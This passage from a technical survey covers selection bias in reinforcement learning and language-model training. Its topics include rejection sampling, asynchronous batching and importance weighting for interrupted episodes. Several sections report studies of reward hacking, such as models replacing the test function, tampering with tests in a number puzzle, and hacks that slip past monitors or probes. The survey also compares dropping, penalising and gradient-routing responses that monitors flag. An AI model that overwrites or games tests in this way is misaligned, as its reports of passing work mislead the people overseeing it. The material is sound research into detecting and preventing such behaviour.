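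The 4 wrongly stopped groups make up only 7% of the 61 mixed groups. But all 4 came from one of the six task types, in which the model had to find an object and place it somewhere. Only 11 groups of this type had mixed rewards, so the rule would have removed over a third of this type's useful groups. In each of the 4 groups, all eight attempts began by searching the drawers in the same order. The attempts differed only after the tenth step, when some found the object and others didn't.

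A group's advantages add up to zero, so the shared opening would have received almost no net update even if the group had been kept. But the model loses evidence about what to do after such a search. More training wouldn't recover it, because the rule would keep stopping the same kind of group as long as the model started with the same search. A trainer could let a random fraction of the flagged groups finish, which would preserve some of the evidence and show how often the rule is wrong.

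### Short responses arrive first

Completion time can bias training even when the trainer doesn't stop or delete any responses. *DORA* (2026) explains that synchronous training waits for every response in a batch before updating the model. Asynchronous training lets updates begin while the model is still generating other responses, so a batch can mix responses from several versions of the model. *BRACE* (2026) reports that asynchronous PPO cut the time per step from 546 seconds to 219 on a search task with responses of up to 32,000 tokens.

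At the start of such training, short responses finish first. For example, 100 generators might each start a new response as soon as the previous one finishes, with half of the responses taking one minute and half taking ten. Before the tenth minute, about 100 short responses arrive and no long ones. Over a long run, long responses make up half of the total, because every response that starts also finishes. But the early model updates use only short responses, and the updated model then generates the next ones.

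*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports this bias in the training of a large language model and warns that the model can overfit to overly short sequences. Its developers limit how many responses from each dataset can run at once, which controls the mix of tasks. They can also discard short responses that return early, to offset the temporary absence of longer ones, until the lengths settle into their long-run distribution.

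*Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a way to avoid the early imbalance without throwing away short responses. Before the first update, the model generates several batches' worth of responses, which gives the long ones time to finish. The trainer sorts the waiting responses into bins by length and draws one from each bin, so every batch covers the full range. According to the report, a length-skewed batch could create a false link between length and reward. For example, if the early responses come mostly from easy problems, short responses will be correct more often even if brevity didn't help.

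GRPO limits this confusion if the trainer waits for a complete group, because it compares responses only with others to the same problem. Responses to easy problems still arrive first, but each comparison is fair. If the trainer instead computes advantages from whichever responses in the group have arrived, the comparison leaves out slow approaches to the problem, just as it does when a scheduler cancels the slowest trials.

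Trainers can create a similar imbalance by sorting problems by predicted response length. Generating responses of similar length together keeps processors busy, because short responses don't have to wait for long ones. But *Adaptive Scheduling Pipeline for Multi-Instance Asynchronous Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that sorting the whole dataset this way puts short responses in early batches and long ones in later batches. Its method therefore forms small batches of similar length and then reorders them into balanced larger groups.

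Long responses face another disadvantage, and this one lasts throughout training. The model may be updated several times while a long response is being written, so long responses tend to be more out of date. *Asynchronous LLM Post-Training* (2026) builds this correlation into its simulated training system. Many systems limit how old the data may be. In Solar Open 2, the trainer masks the outdated opening of a response and drops the whole response if too small a fraction of its tokens is recent. Masking saves many long responses that a stricter rule would discard, but longer responses can still be less likely to be kept. If hard problems need long responses, the age limit then removes more of their data.

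## Filtering rejected outputs in the training of language models

Developers mask an overlong response because it has no answer to check. They also throw away finished responses that a program, a reward model, a person or a monitor has judged unacceptable. In rejection-sampling fine-tuning, this filter is the model's only source of feedback. Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, describe a common version called RAFT:

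1. The model writes several responses to each prompt.
2. A checker scores them, and the trainer keeps only those with the highest reward, typically the correct ones.
3. The trainer fine-tunes the model to make the kept responses more probable, as if they were examples written by people.

The updated model then writes the next batch.

### What the model learns to imitate

Let $k(x,y)$ be the keep probability of response $y$ to prompt $x$. The kept responses to that prompt follow the distribution

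$$\pi_{\text{new}}(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)\,k(x,y)}{P(x)}, \qquad P(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)\,k(x,y),$$

which is the old policy multiplied by the keep probability and rescaled to add up to 1. A model that fits its training data perfectly ends up with this distribution.

If a checker accepts every correct answer and rejects every wrong one, a single perfect round removes all the wrong answers, and further rounds change nothing. The correct answers keep the same proportions relative to each other, so if three quarters of them came from sound reasoning and a quarter from lucky guesses before filtering, the same is true afterwards.

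The effect of a filter with milder preferences grows with each round of training. Suppose half of a model's answers sound confident and half sound cautious, and reviewers accept 90% of the confident ones and 60% of the cautious ones. After one round of training on the accepted answers, 60% of the model's answers sound confident. Each round multiplies the ratio of confident to cautious answers by 1.5, so after five rounds 88% sound confident, even though the reviewers accept most of the cautious ones.

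This corresponds to the gradient formula for deleted episodes with a return of 1 for every kept response and no baseline. The whole update then raises $P$, the chance of passing the filter. Whether the developer wants this depends on how well the filter matches the task.

### How pooling changes the mix of prompts

The formula above treats each prompt separately, but developers usually put all the accepted responses into one dataset. A prompt's share of that dataset is proportional to $P(x)$. If a developer samples equally from easy and hard prompts, and the filter accepts 90% of the responses to the easy ones and 10% of the responses to the hard ones, easy prompts make up 90% of the dataset.

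In *DART-Math*, Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2024) measured this shift in MetaMathQA, a public set of mathematics solutions that another group built by rejection sampling. The hardest of five difficulty levels had the most problems in the original collection but supplied only 10.5% of the accepted solutions, and 51.1% of the hardest problems had no accepted solution.

Their remedy is to have the model keep trying each problem until it has 40 correct solutions or reaches a cap on attempts. Another version collects up to 192 solutions for the hardest problems and fewer for easier ones. Across six benchmarks, models trained on these datasets did significantly better than models trained on an ordinary rejection-sampled dataset of about the same size. *Optimizing Chain-of-Thought Reasoners via Gradient Variance Minimization in Rejection Sampling and RL* (2025) also varies the number of attempts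 per prompt, and reports that this helps policy-gradient methods too.

Quotas restore the original mix and also change the objective. In *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, Davis and Recht (2025) consider a model that answers a prompt correctly with probability $p$. They show that REINFORCE raises the average of $p$ over all prompts if correct answers earn 1 and wrong ones 0. A quota, which collects a fixed number of correct answers per prompt, raises the average of $\log p$ instead. GRPO raises roughly the average of $\arcsin\sqrt{p}$.

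The methods therefore give different weights to easy and hard prompts. For each prompt, let $g_1$ be the average gradient of $\log \pi$ over correct answers and $g_0$ the average over wrong ones. *Asymmetric Prompt Weighting for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) writes GRPO's update as $\sqrt{p(1-p)}\,(g_1 - g_0)$. The other weights in the table follow from $p\,g_1 + (1-p)\,g_0 = 0$, which holds on average when the model is trained on its own fresh responses.

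| Method | Raises the average of | Weight on $g_1 - g_0$ | at $p=0.1$ | at $p=0.5$ | at $p=0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pool all accepted answers | $p$ | $p(1-p)$ | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| GRPO | $\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ | $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Equal quota per prompt | $\log p$ | $1-p$ | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.10 |

Pooling gives the two types of prompt equal weight in the first update, even though 90% of the data come from the easy type. The model learns little from each easy example because it would probably have given such an answer anyway. A 90/10 dataset is therefore not a mistake if the developer wants the highest average accuracy and collects new responses after every update.

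The imbalance matters more when the model makes many passes over a fixed dataset, or when a different model wrote the responses. Both were true in Tong and colleagues' experiments. It also matters when a hard prompt has no accepted responses, because the model learns nothing from that prompt.

Quotas also have drawbacks. If the model solves a problem 1% of the time, collecting 40 correct solutions takes about 4,000 attempts. With a cap of 100 attempts, there is a 37% chance of finding none. Lucky guesses also tend to make up a larger share of the accepted solutions to hard problems. Suppose 1% of attempts at any problem reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. Then about 1% of accepted solutions are faulty on a problem that the model properly solves 90% of the time, compared with half on a problem that it properly solves 1% of the time. A quota collects as many solutions for the hard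 problem as for the easy one.

### Learning only from successes

In some tests, rejection sampling performs nearly as well as more elaborate methods. Xiong and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics and averaged its accuracy over three benchmarks. Accuracy was 23.6% before training, 52.3% after training with RAFT, a form of rejection sampling, and 56.3% after training with GRPO. RAFT++, which adds PPO's probability ratios and clipping to RAFT, reached 56.1%. With a 3-billion-parameter model from another family, RAFT++ reached 27.6% and GRPO 28.4%.

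RAFT++ learned faster at first, but GRPO later overtook it. Xiong and colleagues attribute this to a rapid loss of variety in the model's answers under RAFT++. With four samples per prompt, training raises the probability of the correct approaches that happened to be sampled and lowers the probability of everything else, including correct approaches that weren't sampled.

They also found that negative examples can do harm. Their version of REINFORCE gave $+1$ for a correct answer and $-1$ for a wrong one, without a baseline. If every answer to a prompt was wrong, it lowered the probability of all of them, whereas GRPO gave them all an advantage of zero and so in effect skipped the prompt. Skipping these prompts explained most of GRPO's lead over REINFORCE.

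In *Are complicated loss functions necessary for teaching LLMs to reason?*, Carrino, Sassella and colleagues (2026) found a stronger case for negative feedback in smaller models. They trained three models on 1,800 school mathematics problems. The larger Qwen model, with 1.5 billion parameters, averaged 36.0% on five English-language benchmarks after training with RAFT and 37.3% with GRPO. The smallest model, with 0.5 billion parameters, averaged 19.8% before training, but RAFT lowered its score to 8.7% while GRPO raised it to 25.6%.

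Part of the collapse may come from how the examples were chosen. The version of RAFT tested kept the highest-scoring response to each prompt, and a response could earn a small reward for following the required format. If all eight responses were wrong, the best one could still be a wrong answer in the right format. But the smallest model also got worse, falling to 17.0%, when GRPO was modified to ignore every response with a below-average reward. The larger Qwen model lost only 1.6 points relative to ordinary GRPO.

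### Dropping flagged outputs or penalising them

Trainers can also use filters alongside a reward. In reward hacking, a model earns reward through a flaw in the scoring instead of by doing the task. A trainer with a monitor for this can drop the responses it flags or reduce their reward.

Suppose a model writes ten responses to a programming problem. Two solve it, four fail, and four are hacks that fool the tests. Passing the tests earns 1 point. The table shows GRPO's advantages before it divides them by the standard deviation, assuming the monitor catches all the hacks.

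| Treatment of flagged hacks | Honest solution | Honest failure | Hack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +0.40 | −0.60 | +0.40 |
| Drop before computing advantages | +0.67 | −0.33 | 0 |
| Subtract 1 point | +0.80 | −0.20 | −0.20 |
| Subtract 2 points | +1.20 | +0.20 | −0.80 |

Dropping hacked responses stops GRPO from rewarding them but, as with masked overlong responses, still treats them more favorably than honest failures. In rejection-sampling fine-tuning, by contrast, a dropped response loses probability because the accepted ones gain it. Penalizing a hack by 1 point instead of dropping it gives it the same reward as an honest failure, and a larger penalty gives it a lower reward.

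Dropping the hacks that a monitor catches also leaves a problem when the monitor misses some. Missed hacks keep their full reward, so hacks still have a positive advantage on average, however few are missed. If caught hacks are penalized instead, the penalties can outweigh the rewards from missed ones.

*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) gives an example in which a correct program earned 3 points and one that merely ran earned 0.5. With a monitor that was right 90% of the time and a penalty of 3 points, a hack was worth 0.8 points on average, while an honest attempt was worth about 1.25 after allowing for false alarms.

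### A perfect label and four failed runs

Wong and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, with GRPO on medium and hard programming problems. The model could replace the function that ran the tests and so get full marks without solving the problem. They repeated each experiment with ten random seeds and counted a run as hacking if hacks came to outnumber correct answers. Without a monitor, all ten runs counted as hacking.

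They then dropped every hack, using a label based on the full set of tests instead of a monitor's prediction. Hacking still broke out in four of the ten runs.

The label perfectly identified hacks, defined as responses that replaced the test function and didn't solve the problem. Filtering by this label left in responses that replaced the function but also contained a correct solution, and those that failed even their own tests. Wong and colleagues explain that dropping the full hacks didn't stop training from promoting these related responses, because nothing taught the model that replacing the function was wrong.

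A simple calculation suggests why the related behaviour could grow. Suppose the model solves 20% of problems whether or not it replaces the function:

- Of 100 responses that leave the function alone, 20 are correct and 80 are wrong. The trainer keeps all of them, so 20% earn the reward.
- Of 100 responses that replace it, 20 are correct, 70 are hacks and 10 fail their own tests. The trainer drops the 70 hacks, so 20 of the remaining 30 earn the reward, or 67%.

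Replacing the function doesn't help the model solve problems, but the filter removes most of the failed attempts in which the model replaced it. As with Armstrong's gamble, an action looks better because its bad outcomes are missing from the data. If the trainer had kept the 70 hacks and given them zero reward, both groups would have had a success rate of 20%.

*Steering RL Training*, an earlier benchmark of the same setup with three seeds, found a milder version of the problem. With perfect labels, the trained models hacked about 0% of the time after penalties and 0.9% after dropping. In the runs with dropping, attempts to replace the test function persisted and grew. Across all the monitors tested, four runs with dropping ended with a hacking rate above 20%, compared with one run with penalties.

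### The case for dropping

Penalizing outputs that a detector flags makes the detector's result part of the reward. This trains the model directly against the detector, which can make the detector less reliable. Dropping flagged outputs reduces this pressure but doesn't remove it, because hacks that the detector misses are still rewarded.

Wong and colleagues compared three ways of using a monitor: dropping flagged responses, subtracting a fixed penalty, and subtracting a penalty proportional to the monitor's score. They also varied the size of the penalty and how readily the monitor flagged a response. Increasing the monitor's contribution to the reward made runs less likely to end in hacking but put the monitor's reliability at greater risk. Small penalties did not stop hacking. The heaviest proportional penalty caused 40% of runs to end up producing only incorrect answers.

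The best choice depended on the monitor. For probes, which are small classifiers that read the model's internal activations, dropping flagged outputs completely prevented one kind of decline in reliability that penalties caused, though some runs still learned to hack. For monitors that were themselves language models, dropping had no benefit. Wong and colleagues therefore recommend dropping with probes, and setting a low threshold for flagging so that monitors also catch attempted hacks.

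This advice had mixed results in two other settings. In one, the model answered patients' questions and could earn partial credit for agreeing with a patient's wrong guess. A probe that flagged more freely, combined with easier questions and dropping flagged responses, lowered the hacking rate by 22.4 percentage points and performance by 1.2. On a separate test set, this probe caught 75% of hacks but also flagged 48% of harmless responses. In the other, the model wrote biographies and could score highly by inventing details. The same approach lowered the hacking rate by only 9 points, and dropping flagged responses worked slightly worse than penalizing them. A stronger language-model monitor with a penalty lowered the hacking rate by 86 points.

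When a monitor wrongly flags a harmless response, a penalty discourages everything in it, including good code, while dropping the response only wastes it. In *Steering RL Training*, models scored 2.3% higher on programming with dropping than with penalties from equally accurate monitors. But in one run with dropping, the monitor flagged more than half of all responses. The few hacks it missed then made up a large part of each update, and hacking became the dominant behavior.

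### Cleaning the data before reinforcement learning

Dropping worked much better in Khalifa, Khan and colleagues' *Countdown-Code* (2026), where it happened before reinforcement learning began. The model had to solve a number puzzle by combining given numbers to reach a target. It returned one file with its solution and another with the tests, and it could cheat by changing the tests or the puzzle. The researchers could check the arithmetic themselves, so they knew the true success rate.

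First, they collected 16,000 solutions from a stronger model, o4-mini, and kept the 15,599 that passed the tests. About 1.2% of the kept solutions cheated, and these stayed in because they passed the tests too. Then they fine-tuned several models on the kept solutions and continued with GRPO, rewarding any response that passed the tests. Two of the models had learned to solve the puzzle honestly when trained with GRPO alone. With the fine-tuning added, their cheating rate peaked at 80 to 90% of responses.

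The researchers compared several remedies on one of these models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Removing the cheats before fine-tuning kept cheating near zero throughout the later training and gave the highest true success rate, about 78%. Penalties during reinforcement learning brought cheating below 20% while honest performance recovered and kept improving. Instructions not to tamper with the tests suppressed cheating faster, but the stricter version reduced the true success rate to zero.

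This is consistent with the four failed runs with Qwen3-4B. Fine-tuning on a cleaned dataset teaches the model to imitate honest solutions and can't create new cheats while the dataset stays fixed. In reinforcement learning, the model writes each new batch itself, so when a trainer drops some responses, any related behaviour that gains reward becomes more common.

But cleaning the dataset works only if the model doesn't discover the cheat later. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct didn't discover it when Khalifa and colleagues trained it with GRPO alone. Two of the eight models they tested discovered it without having seen any examples, so a clean dataset might not have stopped them from cheating.

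The two remedies also need different information. Cleaning the dataset requires someone to verify every solution once. A penalty requires a detector throughout training, though here comparing the files before and after was enough.

### Putting flagged outputs into removable parameters

A trainer can control which part of the network learns from flagged responses, instead of dropping or penalising them. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) add two sets of new parameters to a model, called "retain" and "forget". Unflagged responses update both sets, while flagged ones update only the forget set, which the developers delete after training. The monitor that flags responses doesn't change the reward. So that the model works without the forget set, the developers also train it with only the retain set on a similar task that has no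 loophole.

A test of this on the number puzzle used an 8-billion-parameter model and a monitor that recognised only one of three kinds of cheat. With a penalty, the model stopped using that kind but used another in about 26% of responses. With gradient routing, it cheated in up to 38% of responses during training and in almost none after the forget set was deleted. The share of puzzles it solved was also about 16 percentage points higher than before training, similar to the best alternative. In a control run that updated both sets on every response and then deleted one, the model still cheated 22% of the time.

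In six simpler tasks with a much smaller model, dropping flagged responses and penalising them both nearly eliminated the hacks that the monitor could detect, but left high rates of those it couldn't. Gradient routing reduced both kinds of hack.

Ward and colleagues then fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on recorded programming sessions, half of which contained hacks. When a prompt asked it to hack, the model trained with gradient routing never did. A model trained on perfectly filtered data, with every hack removed, hacked about 30% of the time, the same as the untrained model. Without such a prompt, most methods had low hacking rates and the comparison was unclear, partly because each method was run only once.

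Gradient routing often does worse on the intended task than a penalty. If nearly all responses during training are hacks, the model has few legitimate responses to learn from. Useful skills can also end up in the forget set and be removed with it. In two of the six small tasks, performance fell to near zero without the extra training on the retain set alone. The monitors in the reinforcement-learning tests were simple rules, so it is unclear how well the method would work with a language model as the monitor.

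### When the kept outputs cause the problem

All these methods depend on separating bad outputs from good ones, but an output that passes a perfect filter can still teach the wrong behaviour. In a 2025 experiment, researchers gave GPT-4o-mini programming problems in which one test case was wrong. A program could pass every test only by treating that case specially, which the researchers counted as a hack. A system prompt told the model to pass the tests even if that required a hack, and 28% of its responses were hacks.

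The researchers sampled ten responses per problem and selected ones without hacks. A language model and a person then checked the final set of 146 examples. When the researchers fine-tuned the same model on these examples without the system prompt, it hacked more often on new problems than before. The rate was almost as high as after ordinary training on only hacks.

The likely cause is the reasoning in the kept responses. Half of them mentioned the test cases and 32% stated an intention to pass them, even though the final programs contained no cheating. Trained on these responses without the system prompt, the model learned to reason this way unprompted.

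Selection alone can't explain the result. Training on non-hacks with the original system prompt left in place lowered the hacking rate. The difference came from the prompt. If $c$ is the system prompt, the kept responses came from

$$\frac{\pi(y \mid x, c)\,k(x,y)}{P(x,c)},$$

but the training taught the model to produce them from $x$ alone. Weighting each response by $1/k$ wouldn't correct this, because $k$ describes only which responses survived the filter, and the prompt had already changed how the model wrote them.

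The effect also depended on the starting model. The same examples increased hacking in GPT-4o but reduced it in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already hacked often. Even in those two models, leaving the original prompt in place during training reduced hacking further. The researchers doubt that this mechanism explains reward hacking in today's leading models, but the result shows that a trainer needs to check how a response reached its answer as well as whether the answer was acceptable.

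## Importance weighting and its limits

Importance weighting multiplies each sample by the ratio of its probability under the target distribution to its probability under the distribution it was drawn from. It works only if that ratio accounts for everything the intervention changed, so correcting only for the probability that a sample was kept wasn't enough in the system-prompt experiment.

The **policy ratio** corrects for actions that an overseer replaced. If $\pi$ is the policy the trainer wants to learn about and $\rho$ is the policy that produced the data, overrides included, an episode's weight is

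$$\prod_t \frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\rho(a_t \mid s_t)}.$$

The **keep weight**, $1/k$, corrects for episodes that the trainer deleted or cut, where $k$ is the keep probability.

Policy ratios can't correct for deleted episodes, and keep weights can't correct for replaced actions. In Armstrong's gamble, the trainer deletes losing episodes, but nobody replaces the learner's choice to gamble. Every surviving episode therefore has a policy ratio of 1, and the estimate stays too high. If an overseer replaces actions but the trainer keeps every episode, every keep weight is 1, and the replaced actions count in full. Q-learning doesn't need policy ratios, but it still needs keep weights when the trainer deletes episodes.

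Suppose the learner gambles 1,000 times and wins 500, and the trainer deletes 90% of the losing episodes. The 500 wins, with a reward of 2/3 each, and the 50 remaining losses, with a reward of 0, average 0.61. If each remaining loss gets a keep weight of 10, the 50 losses count as 500, and the average returns to its true value of 1/3.

If the trainer deletes every losing episode, importance weighting has no losses left to weight. Deleting 99.9% of them is nearly as bad. In 61% of such datasets, no loss survives and the estimate is 2/3. If one loss survives, its weight is 1,000 and the estimate drops to 0.22.

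Both weights therefore depend on coverage, which means that everything the wanted policy could do must still appear in the data with non-zero probability. For the two weights, the formal conditions are

$$\pi(a \mid s) > 0 \;\Rightarrow\; \rho(a \mid s) > 0 \qquad\text{and}\qquad p_\pi(\tau) > 0 \;\Rightarrow\; k(\tau) > 0,$$

where $p_\pi(\tau)$ is the probability that the wanted policy produces episode $\tau$.

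Gholipour (2026), in *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, draws the same distinction for language models. Policy ratios correct for responses that an older version of the model wrote. Cutting responses short or filtering prompts changes the objective, unless the trainer also accounts for the changed sampling probabilities. A system that trains on old responses and drops some of them needs to multiply the policy ratio by a second weight that corrects for the dropped responses.

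### Armstrong's Monte Carlo learners

Suppose a robot at a cliff edge would always walk on, and an overseer's command to step back takes effect 90% of the time. Walking on has a policy ratio $\rho$ of $1/0.1 = 10$, and stepping back has a ratio of 0. Weighting by $\rho$ discards every overridden episode and counts each of the others ten times. This is valid because a random draw with a known probability decides which episodes are overridden. If a human decides by watching how the episode is going, the trainer doesn't know $\rho$.

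Armstrong studied what happens when the probability of interruption changes from one episode to the next. In episode $n$, the data come from

$$\rho_n = (1-\theta_n)\,\pi + \theta_n\,\pi'_n,$$

where $\pi'_n$ is the overseer's policy and $\theta_n$ is the chance that it takes over in a given state. For each state-action pair in the episode, the learner computes the return $R_n$ after the pair's first appearance, at step $t$, and the weight

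$$w_n = \prod_{j>t} \frac{\pi(a_j \mid s_j)}{\rho_n(a_j \mid s_j)}.$$

Ordinary weighting estimates the Q-value by dividing the sum of $w_n R_n$ by the number of episodes that contain the pair. Normalised weighting divides by the sum of the weights instead.

If the wanted policy has some chance of visiting every state-action pair, both estimates converge to the right Q-values in any of these cases:

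- $\theta_n$ stays below some fixed bound under 1.
- $\theta_n = 1 - 1/\log n$.
- The overseer's own policy gives every action that $\pi$ might take at least some fixed minimum probability.

With the logarithmic schedule, the agent still ignores 7% of interruptions in the millionth episode. An episode that passes through five interruptible states then escapes interruption in all five about once in 500,000 attempts, and when it does, it gets a weight of about 500,000. Because the weights multiply, Armstrong's general condition for convergence doesn't cover a schedule like $1 - c/\sqrt{n}$, which rises faster. Q-learning can still converge under such a schedule because its target extends only one step ahead.

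### A history that recurs forever and still isn't enough

Armstrong also proves that both estimates can fail even if every possible history occurs infinitely often. In the counterexample, the learner reaches a state where action $a$ earns $-1$ and action $b$ earns $-3$. The target policy picks each action half the time, so the true value is $-2$. The overseer always picks $b$, and $\theta_n = 1 - 1/(n\log n)$.

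Action $a$ then occurs in episode $n$ with probability $1/(2n\log n)$. These probabilities add up to infinity, so $a$ keeps occurring forever, but on average only 1.7 times in the first million episodes and 1.9 times in the first billion. When $a$ occurs in episode $n$, its weight is $n\log n$. The weight of $b$ is close to $\tfrac12$.

If $a$ occurs in the millionth episode for the first time, its weight is 13.8 million, and all the earlier episodes together have a weight of about half a million. The two estimates become

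$$\text{ordinary: } -\log n - 1.5 \approx -15.3, \qquad \text{normalised: } -\frac{\log n + 1.5}{\log n + 0.5} \approx -1.07.$$

Neither estimate is close to $-2$. As more episodes with $b$ arrive, the ordinary estimate drifts back towards $-1.5$ and the normalised one towards $-3$. There is an 87% chance that $a$ won't occur again in the next 99 million episodes, in which case the estimates would by then be $-1.64$ and $-2.57$. Later occurrences of $a$ push the ordinary estimate to ever lower values, while the normalised one jumps back to near $-1$ each time.

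### Infinite variance and correlated interruptions

A single episode can cause trouble even at a fixed interruption rate. In another of Armstrong's examples, an action earns 1 point and returns the agent to the start with probability $p$, and otherwise ends the episode. The wanted policy always takes this action. The overseer lets it through with probability $q$ and otherwise ends the episode. After $l$ successful loops, the weight has grown in proportion to $1/q^l$, and the average squared return is proportional to

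$$\sum_l l^2 \left(\frac{p}{q}\right)^l.$$

This sum is infinite when $q \le p$. If $p = 0.9$, interrupting 10% of the actions is enough to make it infinite. The estimate still converges because the interruption rate is fixed below 1, but rare long episodes can make it very inaccurate before then.

Importance weighting can reduce variance as well as increase it. In *Behaviour Policy Optimization*, Goodall, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2025) collect data with a policy other than the learner's own to make their estimates less noisy. Variance is lowest when each outcome is sampled in proportion to its probability under the learner's policy times the size of its contribution to the estimate. A safety overseer tends to do the opposite with large losses, making them rarer in the data than the learner's own policy would.

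The convergence results also assume that the overseer decides independently in each state. In Armstrong's last example, the agent passes through two states in a row and can earn 1 point in each. The overseer prevents it from earning the point in exactly one of them, chosen at random. Each state has an interruption rate of only 50%, so coverage holds for every action separately. But no episode contains both points, although the wanted policy would earn both whenever it passed through the two states. Importance weighting can't correct this because it can only reweight episodes that occur. A human supervisor could produce the same pattern by paying closer attention after letting one risky move through.

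### When the trainer chooses the keep probability

Keep weights are most reliable when the trainer makes the cuts at random and so knows $k$ exactly. Sang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Tokens Are Needed*, use this to save computation when training language models. The model writes a full response and receives its reward, but the trainer updates the model only on a random opening portion. In a response of $T$ tokens with a uniformly random cut, token $t$ survives with probability

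$$p_t = \frac{T-t+1}{T},$$

and the trainer multiplies its contribution by $1/p_t$. Always keeping the first half would save as much computation, but later tokens would have a keep probability of zero.

Sang and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model five times with each method. Ordinary training on all tokens scored 76.8% on a mathematics benchmark, compared with 76.4% for random cuts with weights and 63.3% for the fixed cut. On the 2024 AIME, the scores were 25.7%, 23.6% and 19.0%, respectively. Random cuts reduced the time spent on updates by 29%.

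When the cutoff is drawn uniformly at random, the last token of a 10,000-token response is kept in only one of every 10,000 cuts on average, and it then gets a weight of 10,000. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Does On-Policy Distillation Need to Complete Every Rollout?*, avoid weights this large by letting each response run to the end of the block in which the cutoff falls. With a limit of 10,000 tokens and blocks of 1,000, the largest weight is 10. This method requires generating some extra tokens.

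Zhang and colleagues stop the model while it is still writing, so they also save generation time. They can do this because a stronger teacher model gives feedback on each token. If the only reward came from checking the final answer, a stopped response would have no reward to weight. With their method, the model wrote 25 to 48% fewer tokens, trained 1.3 to 2.2 times as fast and closely matched the accuracy reached with full responses.

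The proof that the average summed update stays the same requires three conditions: the model writes the same way however much space remains, a token's feedback doesn't depend on later tokens, and the stopping point is independent of what the model writes. An overseer who stops episodes because of what the learner is doing violates the last condition, so the trainer must know how the chance of a stop depends on the learner's behaviour.

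### When the trainer has to estimate it

Medical statisticians have studied this problem for decades because patients leave trials, switch treatments or go home early. They call the loss of later data censoring, and it is informative if it is related to the outcome. The standard correction, inverse-probability-of-censoring weighting, multiplies the probabilities of remaining at each visit and divides by the result. If an overseer stops an episode in state $s$ with probability $h(s)$, the weight after $t$ steps is

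$$W_t = \prod_{j=1}^{t} \frac{1}{1-h(s_j)}.$$

In the earlier example of random stops at 2% of steps, each surviving 100-step success counts 7.5 times with these weights, and each surviving 10-step failure counts 1.2 times. This raises the robot's apparent success rate from 14% to the true 50%.

*Informative Censoring*, a paper on COVID-19 deaths in hospitals, introduces the method with 100 patients, 80 of whom went home before day 30. Each of the remaining 20 gets a weight of 5, so they stand in for all 100. But the patients who went home were probably healthier, and giving the other 20 equal weights leaves their average death rate unchanged. The method corrects the bias only if it estimates separate probabilities for patients in different conditions.

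Xuan, Mt-Isa and colleagues (2025), in *Using inverse probability of censoring weighting to estimate hypothetical estimands*, use these weights to estimate what would have happened in a trial if nobody had, for example, switched treatment. This corresponds to asking what a policy is worth if the overseer never steps in. The simpler "per-protocol" analysis discards the data after a switch without weighting the rest, and can introduce a bias when patients switch because of their health. The weights remove this bias under three assumptions:

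- **Recorded causes.** The data include everything that affects both the chance of a switch and the outcome. No statistical test can confirm this.
- **Coverage.** Patients of every kind have some chance of not switching. More data can help if such patients are missing from the sample by chance, but not if their kind always switches.
- **A correct model.** The formula for the probability of a switch has the right form, and so does the model of the outcome.

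To reduce noise, statisticians often "stabilise" the weights by multiplying them by the overall probability of remaining in the trial. Xuan and colleagues show that this can reintroduce an error. In their example, 320 of 800 patients have an event, such as a death, in the first month. Of the 480 left, 120 would have one in the second month, for a rate of 0.344 per patient per month. Half of the 480 then switch treatment at random, leaving 240 patients and 60 events. Giving each remaining patient a weight of 2 restores the correct rate, but the stabilised weight is 1, which gives 0.365 because the second month, when events were less common, counts too little. This matters only because the analysis assumes the same rate in both months. A learner that averages over early and late steps of an episode could make a similar mistake.

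### When the missing outcome caused the gap

The hardest case is when the chance of losing data depends on the missing outcome itself. *Off-Policy Evaluation Under Nonignorable Missing Data* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) studies this case for patients or users who drop out partway through an episode. Off-policy evaluation estimates a policy's value from data that another policy collected.

If dropout depends only on what the data recorded beforehand, the missingness is "ignorable". They prove that a one-step value estimator then converges to the right answer from the complete steps alone, without weights. El Mhamdi and colleagues used a similar condition to justify deleting single steps. If dropout also depends on the next state or reward, the estimate can be biased, and each complete step needs the weight

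$$\frac{1}{1-\lambda(s,a,r,s')},$$

where $\lambda$ is the probability of dropping out. The trainer can't simply fit $\lambda$ to the data, because $r$ and $s'$ are missing whenever someone drops out. The observed data can't even show whether the missingness is ignorable.

Wang and colleagues avoid this problem by using a "shadow variable", a quantity that is related to the missing outcome but has no further effect on dropout once the outcome is known. They choose $\lambda$ so that the complete steps, once weighted, match the full set of steps on the quantities recorded for everyone.

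In 250 simulated datasets, each with 500 episodes of 10 steps, higher rewards made dropout more likely. Using only the complete steps underestimated the policy's value by 0.60 on average, and weighting reduced this error to 0.02. Without weights, the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value 90% of the time with 500 episodes but only 82% of the time with 1,000, because more data made the intervals narrower without moving them closer to the true value. With weights, the intervals contained it 98% of the time with 500 episodes and 94% with 1,000.

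Wei, Qu and Miao (2026), in *Off-Policy Evaluation for Missingness-Aware Policies in MDPs*, consider data in which only rewards go missing. A patient who feels worse may skip a questionnaire, for instance, while the hospital still records the next laboratory results. They use the next state as the shadow variable and look for a "bridge function" $b$ such that

$$\mathbb{E}\big[b(s,a,s') \mid r,s,a\big] = r.$$

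Suppose the reward is 0 or 1, and the next laboratory result is good 80% of the time after a reward of 1 and 30% after a reward of 0. Setting $b = 1.4$ for a good result and $b = -0.6$ for a bad one satisfies the equation, since $0.8 \times 1.4 - 0.2 \times 0.6 = 1$ and $0.3 \times 1.4 - 0.7 \times 0.6 = 0$. If 70% of the steps with missing rewards have good results, those rewards must average $0.7 \times 1.4 - 0.3 \times 0.6 = 0.8$.

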